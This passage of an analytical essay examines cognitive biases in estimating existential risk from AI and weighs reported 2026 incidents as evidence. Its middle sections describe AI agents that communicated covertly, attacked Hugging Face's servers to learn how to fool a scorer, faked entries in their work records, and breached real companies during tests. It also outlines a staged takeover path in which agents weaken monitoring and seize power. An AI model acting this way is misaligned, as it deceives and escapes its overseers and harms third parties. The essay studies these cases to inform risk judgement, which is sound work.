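Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred than how likely both are to occur, and the easier judgement pulls their answer upwards. Suppose AI has a 2% chance of forging a convincing missile warning, and such a warning would have a 10% chance of causing a war. The chance of both is 0.2%. A reader who has just imagined frightened officers staring at the warning has the 10% in mind and may give an answer well above 0.2%.

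A cause or motive tends to have this effect when it explains the event well, seems fairly likely in itself and is one that people would not have thought of unprompted. Skilled scenario writers supply causes like these.

The forecasters in Istanbul are easier to excuse than the students who judged Linda, because the students saw both options together. Each forecaster answered only one question, so none contradicted himself, and some in the first group may not have thought of Poland. If so, 0.14% was too low and 0.47% may have been reasonable. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was closer to the truth. Someone whose estimate rises after reading an AI scenario may therefore have made an error, or may have learned of a route to catastrophe she had overlooked.

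### What happens when people list the parts

Stories are not the only kind of detail that raises estimates. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some "support", meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability is then:

judged probability of A = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for the alternative)

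Dividing a description into its parts usually brings more evidence to mind, so the support grows even though the event is the same. For illustration, suppose that "AI causes an existential catastrophe" has 1 unit of support and "it does not" has 9. The judged probability is 10%. Someone then divides the catastrophe into a takeover, a pathogen and a gradual loss of control, each with 0.8 units:

2.4 ÷ (2.4 + 9) = 21%

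The estimate has doubled without any new evidence. If she also divides survival into its parts, and doing so doubles the support for survival to 18, the estimate falls back to 12%.

The experiments confirmed that a judged probability rises when people unpack the event in question and falls when they unpack the alternative. When there were only two possibilities, people's answers added up to 100%, but with more than two, the probabilities they gave to the parts tended to add up to more than the probability they gave to the whole. This excess was smaller when people judged how often something happens instead of its probability, and larger when the evidence fitted several possibilities at once. For example, a report that an AI system deceived its testers fits a takeover, a forged missile warning and a secret pathogen project. Someone who judges these one at a time may count the report in full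 for each.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock reports the same problem among political experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked them to imagine in some detail how different futures might come about for countries such as Canada, an exercise planners often recommend as a cure for closed minds. It led the experts to raise their probabilities for so many outcomes that the totals went well above 100%, and their forecasts became less accurate. Experts who drew on many different ideas were generally better forecasters than those who saw everything through one big theory, but the exercise harmed their forecasts more because they could imagine every outcome more easily, which made each one seem more likely.

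Tetlock's result is particularly relevant to AI because people who think seriously about existential risk voluntarily do much the same exercise. A reader who studies ten scenarios with an open mind may end up with a higher total estimate of the risk than the evidence warrants.

### Forgetting what is missing from the list

Incomplete lists cause the opposite error. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people use a tree diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. In one experiment, experienced mechanics saw a tree with seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". They imagined 100 cases of a car that would not start and divided them among the branches. A second group of mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches.

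The second group should have moved all the cases that belonged to the missing branches into "all other problems". Instead, people were quite insensitive to what the tree had left out. Suppose the three missing branches account for 40 of the 100 cases and "all other problems" for 8. With the shorter tree, "all other problems" should rise to 48. If a mechanic raises it only to 20, he has wrongly shared 28 cases among the causes he can see, so he overestimates the listed causes and underestimates the unlisted ones.

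Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects, but splitting one branch into two made that cause seem more important. Separate headings may therefore distort a list more than extra detail under one heading. For example, dividing "fear of a rival's AI" in the fault tree for nuclear war into fear for a country's submarines and fear for its missile silos might make that route look more dangerous without any new reason to think it is.

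In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) later tested three explanations for why people neglect causes missing from a fault tree: the missing causes don't come to mind, people are unsure which cases belong under which heading, and people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Such trust makes sense for cars, which fail every day and which mechanics understand well, but much less sense for existential catastrophes from AI, because nobody has observed one and the lists of possible causes are based on argument.

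People make the mechanics' mistake about AI when they refute one scenario and dismiss the rest, treating the "all other problems" branch as empty. For example, a critic might hear that AI could start a nuclear war through a false warning, show convincingly that officers would catch it, and conclude that the whole danger from AI is imaginary.

His refutation may also benefit from vivid detail. An account in which an officer doubts the alarm, a second radar shows an empty sky and a general telephones his counterpart is also a detailed story, and every step in it has to go well. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging by scenarios leads people to overestimate the chance that a plan with many likely steps will succeed, and to underestimate the chance that it will fail in one of many unlikely ways. That warning applies to plans for keeping AI safe as much as to a hostile AI's plans.

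Some dangers don't come to mind when people list possible causes of extinction. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes a survey in which the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans and Dutch people to name, in their own words, the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. Only about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch included AI. Many of the others might have rated AI as a serious danger if the question had mentioned it, so the figures don't show that they considered it harmless. But an estimate built only from the dangers a person thinks of unaided would usually leave AI out.

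People can have a complete list of dangers and still weight them wrongly. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimated how often rare causes of death kill and underestimated common ones. They also overestimated some causes and underestimated others that were equally common, perhaps because some deaths are easier to remember or imagine. If the same bias affects judgements about AI, people will give too much weight to missiles and plagues, and too little to institutions that slowly stop depending on people.

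### Percentages and "1 in X"

The format of a question can affect estimates far more than the details of a scenario. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its 2022 tournament between experts and superforecasters, included a survey of 912 college graduates, who first gave their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" after reading ten examples of known probabilities. These included the 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States.

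| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The first answer for the probability of extinction caused by AI is 600,000 times the second. Nothing about AI explains a difference that large. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write "2%" because it is close to the smallest whole percentage. The same person, after comparing extinction with being struck by lightning and becoming president, may decide that it is less likely than either and write odds of one in tens of millions.

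The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. Listing the same ten examples as percentages would help to separate the two effects, as would using "1 in X" with more common events, such as a die landing on five.

The lower figure is not a reliable measure of the public's real opinion, because many respondents probably had no settled number in mind and produced one to suit the question. An estimate of 1 in 30 million also requires extraordinary confidence. If a person sees even a 1-in-1,000 chance that the tournament's experts were right to say 3%, that possibility alone contributes a risk of about 1 in 33,000, which is 900 times as high. The percentages may well be too high, but the "1 in X" answers are almost certainly too low for anyone who accepts that the experts could be right.

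Experts and superforecasters might be harder to sway. Most of the experts already had views on the subject, and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. But the Institute did not run the same comparison on them, and a 600,000-fold effect could be much smaller in these groups and still be important. Until someone tests them, there is some reason to doubt a median of 3% or 10% from a survey that asks for percentages.

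### How far the experiments apply to AI

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and they say the results are not an unbiased measure of how common such errors are. But knowing a subject well seems to give little protection. When practising physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms, they broke the conjunction rule in 91% of cases on average. Training in statistics helped more, at least when people saw the general event and the detailed one together, as they seldom do in real forecasts. In a version of the Linda problem that asked for ratings, only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error.

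The effect of added detail varies too much between experiments to correct an estimate of existential risk by dividing it by a standard number. Adding an invasion of Poland to the scenario more than tripled the forecasters' estimate, while adding an earthquake raised the students' estimate by about 40%. None of these experiments used a detailed scenario about AI. A book-length scenario contains far more detail than one sentence about Poland, but its readers also have more time to notice weak steps and more chance of coming across objections.

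People who have thought about existential risk for years may be hard to persuade by any means. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side in the tournament materially changed the other's views, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Vivid stories probably affect newcomers most, because they have no considered estimate to defend.

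Vivid detail also can't explain most of the disagreement among forecasters. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's answers, left out answers of zero and found that the 95th percentile estimate of annual extinction risk was between 66,500 and 489,000 times the 5th, depending on the category. Removing an error of the size found in Istanbul would barely narrow that gap.

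People can find out whether their ordinary forecasts are biased by waiting for the results. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that feedback on existential risk is slow and that good substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The tournament's shorter-term questions have not supplied one, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about existential risk. A forecaster therefore can't learn from experience whether vivid stories have inflated her total estimate or whether she has left out many of the routes to catastrophe, but she can check whether her estimates are consistent with one another.

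### A procedure for correcting an estimate

The following steps address both errors:

1. **Estimate the total before reading any scenarios.** State the outcome and the date, and write the answer both as a percentage and as "1 in X". Someone who is comfortable with 6% but thinks "1 in 17" sounds absurd has not yet decided what she believes.
2. **List routes to survival as fully as routes to disaster.** The four survival stories, from a technical plateau to effective oversight, are a good start. Give the two lists similar detail, and assign each possible future to one heading only.
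3. **Check that the probabilities are consistent.** A detailed scenario can't be more likely than the general event that contains it, and all the headings together must come to 100%.
4. **Reserve a share for what is not listed.** Unlisted causes can lead to survival as well as disaster, so divide the share between them.

The purpose of an uninformed first estimate is to give a person something to compare with her later answer, so that she notices a change and has to explain it. The estimate may be poor, and she may cling to it.

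Counting cases makes consistency easier to check. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. In 65% of the answers the second figure was higher, which is impossible because the second group is part of the first. The error rate fell to 31% when the students first estimated how many of the men were over 55. It fell to 25% when the question asked for a number out of 100 men instead of a percentage, and to 11% with both changes. A forecaster can similarly imagine 1,000 possible futures and count how many fall into each category.

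Suppose a woman puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 6%, or 60 futures in 1,000. She then reads several scenarios and estimates separately how many of the 1,000 futures fall under each heading. Her estimates add up to 1,250, so she multiplies each by 0.8 to bring the total back to 1,000.

| How the future turns out | Judged separately | Scaled to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 50 | 40 |
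| People gradually lose control | 40 | 32 |
| AI helps someone release a pathogen | 25 | 20 |
| AI causes a nuclear war | 5 | 4 |
| Catastrophe by another route | 5 | 4 |
| Survival: AI never becomes powerful enough | 300 | 240 |
| Survival: governments ban dangerous research | 200 | 160 |
| Survival: powerful AI has safe goals | 400 | 320 |
| Survival: people detect and disable unsafe AI | 200 | 160 |
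| Survival for another reason | 25 | 20 |

If she had counted only the catastrophes, she would have reported 12.5%. Scaling lowers this to 10%. The method is crude because it assumes she exaggerated every heading by the same proportion, so she should adjust any heading she has reason to distrust.

Her two "other" lines also look too small, since together they hold only 24 futures in 1,000. She reserves 100 for them instead and guesses that 20 of those end in catastrophe. After she scales down the listed headings to fit the remaining 900, the total probability of catastrophe is about 11%. If she had guessed 50 instead of 20, the total would have been about 14%. That guess affects her estimate more than most of the details in the scenarios she read, and she has very little evidence for it.

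Finally, she compares the 11% with her original 6%. About 3 of the 5 extra percentage points come from a gradual loss of control, which she had never considered, so she keeps them. The only reason she can find for the other 2 is that the takeover story was gripping, so she removes them, which leaves 9%. If her original 6% already included an allowance for routes she hadn't thought of, that allowance covered some of the risk from a gradual loss of control, and her answer should be lower than 9%.

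## Weighing real incidents as evidence

Nobody can check an estimate of existential risk against past catastrophes, but some of the smaller events people warned about have happened. In July 2026 two leading AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Because these incidents happened, nobody has to guess their likelihood, as they would for a hypothetical scenario. But an incident can still mislead, as a vivid story can, if people draw more from it than it supports.

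The chess argument assumes that AI has an advantage over people, that its goals conflict with theirs, and that it has the means to act. Each incident bears differently on these three premises.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Each agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't let an attacker in.

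Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what happened next. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. On 11 July they began a large-scale attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and ran their own code on its servers. About 700 agents took part before Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

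Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the answers the agents already had would have passed. Early accounts, including a late July report in Fortune (2026), described the attack as an attempt to steal answers from Hugging Face's data that would let the models pass the test.

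The incident is substantial evidence for the premise about conflict. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they thought it would help the group's efforts to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board took part. At least one agent refused after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious, according to an extract that a reader quotes under the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. About 7% of the agents whose records the investigators examined had also faked entries in them. These entries were small experiments aimed at the scorer, but people would have read the same records.

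The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems have lasting goals hostile to people. The agents were trying to pass a test. Some volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs early. This doesn't fit the idea that a system will protect itself whatever its goal, though it is consistent with a group of agents sharing an aim. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

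The agents showed they had the means to get from a test into another company's servers. The evidence on advantage is mixed. Together they achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, but they never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period under investigation.

The findings also warrant caution. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them. About 5% of the attacking agents were copies of that model, and the rest were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model. The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them. OpenAI also limited what they could examine and publish, and another LessWrong reader called the terms extremely restrictive. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions and say OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

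### Breaches at other developers

OpenAI's first disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs, which works out to about one incident per 47,000 runs. This rate doesn't show how readily the models would attack a real target, because most of the runs may never have given them the chance.

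According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the models were told to practise hacking and wrongly assumed that they were still in a simulation. A model that attacks a real company because it thinks the company is part of the exercise is trying to do what its developers asked, so the incidents are stronger evidence about means than about conflict. Each model's behaviour after there were signs that its target was real is better evidence about conflict, and Paganini notes that the three models behaved differently at that point.

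The Anthropic cases also show that an AI system can do harm without having unwanted goals. A military system could likewise be dangerous if it mistook a real crisis for an exercise. The tests don't show how often a military system would make that mistake, or whether officers would catch it.

In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its own report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cybersecurity tests. Wijk and colleagues cite it when they note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Behaviour that appears in models from several developers is less likely to be a quirk of one company's training, which strengthens the evidence about conflict. But the developers use similar methods and tests, so several reports are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

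### Security failure or alignment failure

Some security specialists see the Hugging Face attack mainly as a failure of OpenAI's defences. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in the company's monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A sceptic about existential risk could draw on both articles, though neither argues against that risk. The sceptic could say that companies have always suffered break-ins through badly isolated systems, and that they know how to isolate systems better.

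OpenAI only partly accepts this explanation. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company traced the behaviour back to May and concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Poor security explains how the agents were able to attack, but not why they tried, so better security would fix only part of the problem. However, the agents' task was to hack something, which makes their attack less surprising than one by a system that was supposed to be doing someone's accounts.

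A reader of Cotra's later essay on the attack offers a simpler explanation than "rogue agency", which is that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task, and communicating and hiding information helped them do so. This may well be right. It is also close to what people who fear AI have long predicted, since they argue that a system can become dangerous in pursuit of almost any goal. The explanation would be reassuring if developers could easily teach models which means are off limits, but these agents put enormous effort into getting around written instructions to use only the intended flaw.

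OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the agents' activity as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not assess those guardrails, but they think the safeguards OpenAI had switched off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. If so, similar models are less dangerous to the public than the incident suggests, at least while the safeguards work and developers keep them on.

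### From a breach to an existential catastrophe

The most alarming published reading comes from one of the investigators. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, compares the attack with the usual cheating of six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test so that it passed. Measured from there, she thinks the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a secret operation running inside an AI company. From there, she thinks a takeover could plausibly follow in stages:

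1. Agents set up the secret operation.
2. They weaken the company's monitoring and draw newer, more capable models into the group.
3. The company hands over so much work that the agents control its operations and the development of future AI.
4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those systems.
5. The agents use that dependence to seize power.

Cotra's 50% measures how far the agents' behaviour has progressed towards a takeover, not how likely a takeover is, since that progress could still reverse or be blocked. For illustration, if each of the five stages had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of a takeover would be about 3%. At 80% each, it would be about 33%. The Hugging Face attack is evidence mainly about the first two stages. The third and fourth depend on what companies and governments choose to do, and the attack could make them more cautious.

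She also warns that no clearer sign may come before it is too late. The July agents were not trying hard to hide from people, but future agents might be. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to wait for better evidence, because a fall in known incidents could mean either that models behave better or that they hide their behaviour better.

The incident does not show that AI agents could complete most of the remaining steps to extinction. The agents did not control factories, laboratories or weapons, and they depended on computers that people ran. RAND thought an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction. The attack offers some evidence about deception, but none of an intention to kill people or an ability to survive without them.

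The incident changes the nuclear case very little. In the fault tree for nuclear war, unauthorised access has a 0.1% chance of causing a war over 25 years. If someone doubles that figure because the agents were better hackers than she had thought, the chance that AI causes a nuclear war rises from 3.96% to 4.05%, and the added existential risk is still about 0.04%. Even doubling the figure may be too much, because a company that serves files over the internet is much easier to reach than an isolated missile system.

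### Two readers of the same incident

How far the attack should change a total estimate depends on its likelihood ratio. Suppose two readers, Anna and Ben, consider two possibilities. In the first, current training tends to produce systems that pursue unwanted goals and conceal them, and the total risk is 30%. In the second, developers can train such behaviour away, and the total risk is 2%. All of these figures are illustrative. Both readers begin by giving the first possibility a 25% chance, so they start with the same total:

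(0.25 × 30%) + (0.75 × 2%) = 9%

Anna is struck by how many agents joined an attack they recognised as wrong. She thinks an incident like this had a 60% chance of happening by mid-2026 if training tends to go wrong, but only 20% if developers can fix the problem. This likelihood ratio of 3 raises her probability that training tends to go wrong from 25% to 50%, and her total estimate of existential risk rises to 16%.

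Ben notices that OpenAI gave the agents impossible hacking tasks, switched off safeguards and missed the warning signs. He thinks an attack under those conditions had a 60% chance of happening in the first case and a 50% chance in the second. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which raises his total only to about 10%.

Anna and Ben disagree about what models would have done if training were basically sound, which nobody has observed. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and they can agree on every fact in the investigators' report. Further tests could help to settle the disagreement. Anna would have reason to move towards Ben's view if agents stopped attacking once they had clearer instructions and tasks they could complete, and Ben towards hers if agents kept attacking after developers had trained them not to.

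Anna can also check whether she counts quiet periods as evidence. If an attack should raise her estimate, then reaching mid-2026 without one should have lowered it, from 9% to 6% on her own figures. Anyone who raises her estimate after each incident but never lowers it in quiet periods will end up with a high figure whatever the truth is.

The total risk also depends on how people respond to the attack. If the attack leads companies and governments to adopt safeguards that cut the risk by a third in both cases, Anna's total would be 10.7% and Ben's would be 6.7%, lower than where he started. An incident can therefore be bad news about AI systems and still leave the total risk lower than before.

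CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions whether a single probability is the right tool when most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. Its example is a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. The evidence supports a one-in-six chance of rolling a star, but it doesn't rule out four in six. CSET recommends methods that report both figures, called "belief" and "plausibility". The July attack has raised the belief figure for AI danger, but it is much weaker evidence about how great the danger could be. The drawback of reporting a range is that a government deciding whether to pay for a safeguard still has to choose how much weight to give each end.

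### What forecasters expected to change their minds

Three years before the attack, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed about AI what events would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the eight-week project, held in spring 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

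The participants looked for events whose outcome would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. The table shows three of them. The likelihood ratios are rough because they come from applying Bayes' rule to the groups' median answers, which may belong to different people.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned group's estimate if it happens, and if not | Sceptics' estimate if it happens, and if not | Implied likelihood ratios (concerned, sceptics) |
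|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation | 25%, 22.8% | 1.00%, 0.10% | 1.1, 9 |
| Developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30%, 17.8% | 0.20%, 0.12% | 1.6, 1.6 |
| AI causes two deadly events, the second worse than the first | 17%, 23.4% | 1.30%, 0.10% | 0.7, 13 |

The first row shows that the groups used evidence differently. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond strongly to a demonstration. The concerned group would learn little from one because they already found the theory convincing. Even so, a tenfold increase would take the sceptics only to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to this question, one of the best they found, would reduce the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or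 by roughly 5%.

The second row is the closest to what happened in 2026. OpenAI deactivated the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and restricted access to it. That counts only if breaking into a company to learn about a scorer is "power-seeking behavior", and the two groups might well disagree about that. Rosenberg and colleagues anticipated this problem. When making a forecast, someone who expects AI to be dangerous imagines an alarming version of the event, while a sceptic imagines one that barely meets the definition. But if both groups agreed that the event had occurred, their answers imply that it should change their estimates by about the same ratio, and they would still be at 30% and 0.2%.

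In the third row, the concerned group's estimate falls after two deadly events, possibly because its members would expect governments to act. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates during the project, three cited the growing attention to AI policy. But when the group gave quick answers to a similar question, its median rose to 37%, so the fall is not a very secure result.

Participants were asked about each event separately, not about several happening together. The project also defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. That definition excludes a future in which AI systems take control of a society that keeps functioning, which is the outcome Cotra's stages lead to.

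The sceptics were more worried about the long run than their estimates for 2100 suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. If much of the disagreement is about speed, a single incident in 2026 can't settle it, but a series of increasingly serious incidents would be harder to reconcile with the later date.

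The institute hoped that by 2030 the answers would also show whose short-term forecasts had been better. That may not settle the larger question, since forecasters' short-term accuracy in its 2022 tournament did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk.

### Whether estimates have moved

The largest surveys, including those by AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute, can't yet show how the incidents affected estimates, because they were conducted before July 2026. In late 2025, the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from "dangerous capabilities", a category that includes deception, cyberattacks and the ability of AI systems to spread copies of themselves. This estimate is a useful baseline because the July attack involved both deception and cyberattacks. Asking the same experts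 the same question again would give better evidence of a change than any number of new estimates from other people, though the difference would also reflect everything else that had happened since 2025.

Some people did change their minds about how models behave. Cotra lists five things she had been wrong about before the investigation, including the number of agents, their motive and their willingness to make sacrifices for one another. She calls the attack far more severe than she had expected, but doesn't say how probable she thought a catastrophe was before or after it.

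The estimates that researchers and executives gave reporters in September 2026 are harder to interpret, because most of the figures Axios collected come without dates or earlier answers for comparison. Axios also reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Axios says they would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The July agents made some progress on the first four, and Wijk and colleagues describe no attempt to resist shutdown.

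A broad range, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20%, can also hide a real change. Someone who moved from 12% to 16% after the attack would have given it a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, more than Ben did, but could still state her estimate as 10% to 20%.

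## Choosing examples to explain the risk

Most people will hear about existential risk from AI in a headline, a talk or a conversation, through an example that somebody else chose. Few will read the investigators' account of the Hugging Face attack, and fewer will estimate the risk themselves. Someone explaining the risk has three main options: compare AI with a familiar danger, describe a specific scenario, or argue in general terms without saying how a catastrophe would happen. Each option invites different criticisms and misunderstandings.

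### Comparing AI with a known danger

The best-known comparison comes from the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which more than 300 researchers and executives signed in May 2023. It calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The organisers wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to show experts how many others shared them. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, explained the nuclear comparison in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, saying that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI would need the same level of effort.

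The comparison is short and needs no technical background, and people who disagree about how AI might cause extinction could sign the same statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in a July 2023 YouGov poll. But people can agree with the statement without treating AI as a top concern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey in which about 10,000 people in five countries ranked AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

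Some readers have read more into the comparison than the signatories wrote. Fortune (2023) reported a threat "on par with nuclear warfare and global pandemics". Field's (2025) survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, similarly describes scientists as citing risks "comparable to nuclear war". The signatories said that these dangers all deserve priority, not that they are equally likely or equally deadly. As a measure of severity, the comparison would understate their concern, because they were warning about extinction and a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

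A listener may also conclude that AI is dangerous because it might start a nuclear war. The signatories listed nuclear war as a separate danger, so proof that AI can't launch missiles would not count against their statement.

People who take the risk seriously disagree about how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, Nielsen thinks AI would be harder to keep from spreading than them. In 2023 he noted that small open-source groups could already build better models than GPT-3, which had required a large team and budget only a few years before.

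Comparing AI to nuclear weapons can also lead people to support the opposite of the policy the speaker wants. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, one reader wrote that if nuclear weapons did not exist, the United States should try to get them as soon as possible, because another country might break an agreement in secret. Someone who reasons this way could hear "AI is like nuclear weapons" as an argument for racing to build AI. It therefore helps to say which similarity matters. The history of nuclear weapons is good evidence that rival governments can cooperate against a shared danger, but weak evidence that the same controls would work on AI.

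Critics of the 2023 statement also questioned the signatories' motives. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. An article in The Wire Science asked why people who build and profit from AI were leading the call, and suggested that talking about a hypothetical threat demands much less of them than dealing with the harm AI already does. Nielsen finds explanations based on self-interest too glib. Many prominent people who warn about AI have given up large sums to do so, and sceptics who hope to profit from AI have an even stronger interest in staying alive. Doubts about motives justify checking an argument carefully, but they can't refute it.

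### Telling a specific scenario

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems speed up AI research over the following few years until they far surpass people. It has two endings, one in which AI kills humanity and one in which people keep control. A story like this answers critics who ask exactly how a catastrophe would happen, and gives them specific steps to dispute.

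Nielsen uses a scenario to explain the risk without asking anyone to believe it. In his example, a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to design a deadly virus and help release it. A sceptic says that developers will train AI to refuse, and Nielsen answers that people can remove such training cheaply. The sceptic then doubts that such a virus is possible. Nielsen admits that nobody knows, but points out that scientists once accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. He thinks the best objection is that governments and other institutions would prevent the attack, for example by controlling laboratory equipment. Readers who remain sceptical should at least know which step they reject.

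A long scenario is easy to criticize because it fails if any essential step fails. Its writers also have to include details that nobody can know, and readers may mistake these for the main claim. If a scenario sets an AI takeover in 2027 and the year ends without one, some people will conclude that the danger has passed, although a wrong date is only weak evidence that a takeover couldn't happen later.

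*Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024), a Future of Life Institute page, uses several short examples instead of one long story. They include biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI in nuclear command. Eisenpress warns that these are not "even the most likely risks", only cases in which the danger is already visible, but readers may remember the examples and forget the warning. For the nuclear case he relies on *Artificial Escalation*, a fictional video from the institute, which can help people picture a danger but can't show that it is likely.

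In another of his examples, Eisenpress slips from treating harm as possible to treating it as likely. Researchers had GPT-4 play a stock trader in a simulation, and it traded on an illegal tip and then lied to its manager. Eisenpress rightly calls this a proof of concept, but he adds that real harm from deceptive AI is "only a matter of time". One simulation could not support that forecast, although the incidents of 2026 have since given it some support.

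Advocates are divided over whether stories that resemble fiction help. Trippenbach and colleagues think films such as *The Terminator* have helped people imagine losing control of AI, but have also made the idea seem like a superhero story. They expect *AI 2027* to feel unrealistic to most readers, because people tend to underestimate how fast exponential growth becomes. Yet they credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing both opinion and policy. They think the film worked because nuclear destruction was close to people's experience. Schools taught children about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

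If they are right, a story in which AI starts a nuclear war should be easier to believe than one about swarms of microscopic machines, but that would not make the nuclear story any more likely. Nielsen makes a similar point about science fiction, where faster-than-light travel can seem plausible even though it would cause severe problems in the real universe.

### Arguing in general terms

The third option is to give premises and a conclusion, as in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One of the ten moves in a few steps from AI systems with goals of their own to a future that AI controls. The page lists counterarguments beside each argument. As with the chess argument, refuting a particular story does not refute this reasoning, and a listener can say which premise she doubts.

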